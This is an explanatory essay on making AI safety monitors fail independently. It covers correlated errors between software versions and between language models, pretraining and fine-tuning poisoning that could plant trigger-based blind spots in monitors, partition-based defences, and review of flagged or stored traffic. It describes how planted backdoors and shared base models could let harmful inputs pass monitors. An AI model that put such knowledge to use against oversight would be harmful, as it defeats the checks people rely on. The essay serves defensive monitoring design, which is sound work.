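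Software engineers tried to make failures independent long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority answer. The method assumes that people working apart will make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been heavily tested.

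Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if failures were independent. On two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since every shared fault in the early analysis affected versions from both. One fault arose when programmers had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle used in the calculation can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. This made one version fail 231 times and another version 37 times, and all 37 cases were among the 231.

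Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that separately written versions may be less reliable together than they would be if they failed independently, not that extra versions are useless. The question has become practical again because AI has made extra versions easy to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes.

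Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't establish independence when failures are very rare. If two monitors each miss one harmful input in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both should miss the same input one time in a million. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take three million harmful test inputs with no joint misses, and those inputs still wouldn't contain an attacker's trigger.

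#### Some inputs are just harder

Monitors can fail together even if they share no components. Suppose two monitors always catch the same 90% of harmful inputs, and each has a 50% chance of missing any of the remaining 10%, independently of the other. Each misses 5% of all harmful inputs. Both miss 2.5%, ten times the rate expected if their misses were independent across all harmful inputs, and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.47. Knight and Leveson suspected a similar effect in software, because most programmers make mistakes on some parts of a problem.

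Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this effect in seven safeguards around a small chat model. They attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests and recorded which succeeded. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the safety classifier, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, similar to the 0.62 between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. How readily the chat model complied with each request accounted for about 71% of the association between safeguards.

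The correlations came from attacks tailored to each safeguard, so they don't measure how often two safeguards miss the same input. A developer also has to test the assembled system. When Alotaibi and Ahmed did so, the full set refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with 60% estimated from the separate parts. The additional safeguards also provided little protection. Against the main attack, the safety classifier alone cut the success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six made no measurable difference.

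### Mistakes that language models have in common

Language models from different companies often learn from similar text, so their mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company overlapped more. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers adjusted for company and architecture.

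This statistic doesn't transfer directly to monitors. A monitor that answers yes or no can be wrong about a harmful input in only one way, so two monitors that both miss it always give the same wrong answer. The important measure for monitors is how often they miss the same inputs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes closer to this. For yes-or-no answers it reduces to

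(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two monitors are each right 95% of the time and agree on 95% of inputs. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²), so the score is (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. When two monitors have the same error rate, as here, this score equals the correlation between their errors.

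Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. They also had nine models judge other models' answers, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The rise in similarity is bad for oversight because developers rely more on AI monitors as models become more capable.

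More recent work suggests that choosing dissimilar models helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated how alike 38 models are by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts, since texts with similar patterns take less space when compressed together. It then measured shared mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance. The most alike pairs averaged 0.167 and the least alike 0.086, so careful selection roughly halved the overlap but didn't remove it. Selecting pairs by the meaning of their answers didn't help, as the most and least alike pairs averaged 0.141 and 0.139.

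A majority vote among monitors doesn't solve the problem, because it can overrule the one monitor that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of its questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Someone taking an exam couldn't use that, since nothing shows which model to believe. But a monitoring team can send an input to a person whenever any monitor flags it, though this causes more false alarms.

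### When the monitor and the watched model share a base

Developers often build a monitor from the same base model as the system it watches, so poisoning that model's pretraining text could affect both. The poison might also make a later attack easier. A base model already trained on text about monitors ignoring a certain phrase might need fewer malicious fine-tuning examples to learn to ignore it. Nobody has shown this, but a developer could measure it.

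The direct attack works only if the fault survives the training that turns a base model into a classifier. It may not, because backdoors meant to make a model answer harmful requests have often failed to survive ordinary refusal training, and classifier training focuses even more on recognising harm. But an attacker could write the poisoned data specifically about classifiers, and training on harmful requests that never contain the trigger might then leave the fault in place.

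Experiments on chat models and agents give mixed answers:

- Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 7 billion parameters. For three of their four attack goals, the effect was still measurable after chat training. The simplest attack persisted at 0.001%.
- *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often models preferred an answer that the poison favoured. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect after instruction tuning. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%.
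- In one set of tests by Hu and colleagues, clean fine-tuning made the fault stronger. Their largest model ran the attacker's command in about 1% of single attempts after pretraining, 16% after the first stage of fine-tuning and 12.5% after the last. Poison written in a different style never got above 0.3%.

The rise in the third experiment probably happened because the model learned to run commands only during fine-tuning. If so, testing a base model may miss a fault that appears only once the model has been made into a monitor.

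None of these models was a safety classifier. Bowers and colleagues left tests of poisoned pretraining data to later work when Anthropic published their experiment in April 2026, and nobody seems to have run such a test on a classifier since.

#### The case for separate pretraining

Until somebody runs that test, the cautious choice is to build at least one monitor from a base model with different pretraining. Pretraining a four-billion-parameter base from scratch takes roughly 5,000 times as much computing as fine-tuning one on 33,000 examples of 500 tokens each. The fine-tuning takes 16.5 million tokens, whereas the ratio Souly and colleagues used, 20 tokens per parameter, gives 80 billion tokens for pretraining.

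Using another supplier's base model costs far less, but models from different suppliers may still share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A developer can run the same comparison on candidate base models before choosing one.

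Separate pretraining runs may also use the same web pages, so both models could train on the same poisoned documents. A base model trained only on text collected before the attacker posted anything would avoid this, but it would be out of date.

Combining monitors from separate origins may not improve ordinary accuracy. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 monitors from nine pretraining lineages and found no measurable gain in detection from mixing lineages once the monitors were equally skilled. That result covers ordinary mistakes, whereas the reason to add a second lineage is to protect against a planted fault, which a benchmark without planted faults can't measure. The extra monitor still has to be good enough to catch what the main one misses, so a weak model from an unusual source would be a poor choice.

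### One classifier for each part of the data

Different base models don't help if the developer fine-tunes them all on the same poisoned examples. Deep partition aggregation, from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limits what a given number of bad examples can do, without anyone having to find them. It works as follows:

1. Compute a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of k parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself.
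2. Train one classifier on each part, with fixed settings and a fixed random seed, so that the same data always gives the same classifier.
3. Show each new input to all k classifiers and take the majority verdict.

Each example is in only one part, so adding or removing it can change only one classifier's vote. Suppose 51 classifiers vote 45 to 6 that an input is harmful. If 19 poisoned examples each changed one vote, the result would be 26 to 25 and the input would still be classified as harmful, but 20 could reverse the result. In general, a lead of L votes protects against L/2 added or removed examples, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

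The developer has only the data that may already contain poison, but the guarantee also covers removing poisoned examples from it. If the classifiers trained on that data vote 45 to 6, then removing up to 19 poisoned examples would not have changed the verdict. The guarantee holds whether or not the input contains a trigger, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) confirms.

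Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part. The vote of 45 to 6 therefore withstands only nine alterations. A developer can make relabelling an example count as one change by computing the hash from the text without the label, which keeps the example in the same part.

#### The price in accuracy

More parts mean more votes but less data for each classifier. Levine and Feizi's results on images show how quickly the loss of data reduces accuracy. The last column gives the number of training images that can be added or removed with the vote still provably correct on at least half of the test images.

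| Training images | Parts | One classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Road signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| Everyday objects | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Everyday objects | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

For road signs and everyday objects, adding more parts reduced accuracy and made the guarantee worse, because the classifiers were weaker and no longer agreed by a wide margin.

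Fine-tuned monitors may lose less accuracy, because a language model has already learned most of what it needs before it is trained on labelled examples. Another version of the method had a similar head start: all the classifiers began with visual features learned from the full set of images without labels. With 50 parts, the vote classified 91% of everyday objects correctly and withstood 25 changed labels. With 1,000 parts, it classified 89% correctly and withstood 392. But this version protects only against changed labels and assumes that the images themselves are trustworthy. For monitors, this would mean assuming that the base model is trustworthy. If all 51 classifiers start from one poisoned base, they can all inherit its fault, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

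Bowers and colleagues needed about 32 examples to plant a backdoor. For a majority vote to withstand that many poisoned examples, a developer would need at least 65 classifiers that would all agree without the poisoning, each trained on a separate set of about 500 of the 33,000 examples. Classifiers trained on so little data could perform very poorly on rare subjects. If the data includes 50 examples about one weapon, most classifiers would see one or none, and the vote could develop a blind spot for that weapon without anyone planting it.

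Another option is to lower the number of votes needed for a flag. If ten of the 51 are enough, an input that 45 classifiers would call harmful gets through only if poisoning flips at least 36 of those votes. The drawback is that a harmless input with six votes against it needs only four more to cause a false alarm. For a monitor this tradeoff is often worthwhile, because false alarms come to light when users complain about them.

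Running 51 language models on every message would be too expensive for most services, but probes are small enough to run in that number. Cunningham and colleagues reported 377,000 operations per token for a probe, so 51 probes would need about 19 million, far fewer than the 8 billion for a small separate model. Poison could still affect every probe, because they all read the same activations.

Later research has mostly refined the method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each training example to train several classifiers, chosen according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, no defence can beat partitioning by more than a constant factor, provided each classifier learns from as few examples as possible.

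### Disagreement as an alarm

Two monitors can reveal a fault even when nobody knows the right answer, because one may flag what the other passes. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that detected faults by comparing two programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On the railway around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

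Both systems had a safe state. An AI agent often has one too, because the wrapper can hold a payment or a change to production code until a person has looked at it. Holding every chat reply on which two monitors disagree would be harder to justify. In a service with a million exchanges a day, two monitors that each have a 1% false alarm rate, with independent errors, would disagree on about 19,800 harmless exchanges daily.

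For chat, the developer can count disagreements between monitors by category and watch for changes. Suppose that in one category, monitor B averages two flags a day on exchanges that monitor A passed, and one day it flags ten. If these events are independent, the chance of ten or more in a day is about 1 in 20,000 for a single category. Across 200 categories, it would happen by accident about once every three and a half months, rare enough to investigate each time. A new version of A that is blind to the category would produce such a jump on its first day. A sudden wave of attempts that A handles badly for innocent reasons would also produce one, so somebody has to read the cases.

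A hidden trigger that one person uses twice a year may produce only two disagreements between monitors, too few to stand out in a daily count. They look like any other disagreements until somebody reads them. Agreement is even weaker evidence, because monitors can make the same mistake. Engineers once proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions and treating matching outputs as correct, but Knight and Leveson found 1,255 shared failures between software versions, which such a test could miss.

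### Choosing what people read

People can read only a tiny share of what a monitor passes. If one in 100,000 unflagged items is harmful and reviewers read 1,000 a day at random, they will find a harmful item about once every 100 days.

A second monitor can better select which exchanges reviewers read. In a service with a million exchanges a day, about ten harmful ones would get past the live monitor daily. If each monitor misses 5% of harmful exchanges and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor would catch 47.5% of those ten. If its threshold sends 1,000 exchanges a day to the reviewers, they would find nearly five harmful ones daily with the same amount of reading.

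This gain disappears for any fault the two monitors share. The developer can divide the 1,000 places in the sample among several monitors with different base models and training data, and fill some at random. Reading random picks is a slow way to find anything, but only their results don't depend on a monitor's judgement.

#### Re-scoring stored traffic

The second monitor can score traffic after the fact, so it can be a larger and slower model than any that could run live. If each check costs 100 times as much as one by the live monitor, re-scoring 1% of traffic doubles the monitoring bill. The developer can pick that 1% partly at random and partly from accounts with earlier flags or exchanges that scored just below the threshold.

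Re-scoring is worth doing on a schedule, not just after an incident. Each time the developer approves a new monitor, they can run it over stored traffic and list the exchanges that it flags but the old monitor passed. Some will reflect deliberate policy changes, but others may reveal a trigger for the first time, perhaps months after it was used. By then it is too late to block the reply, but the developer can still close the account, search for the same phrase elsewhere and repair the monitor that missed it.

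Checking stored conversations again with newer monitors can also catch attacks that earlier monitors missed. An attacker who plants a trigger in June can study the monitors in use then, but not one that another team will build from a different base model in December. The stored exchange will still contain the trigger if the attacker can't edit the log and the company hasn't deleted it. A company that keeps conversations for only 30 days, which may be justified for privacy, has 30 days in which a better monitor can help.
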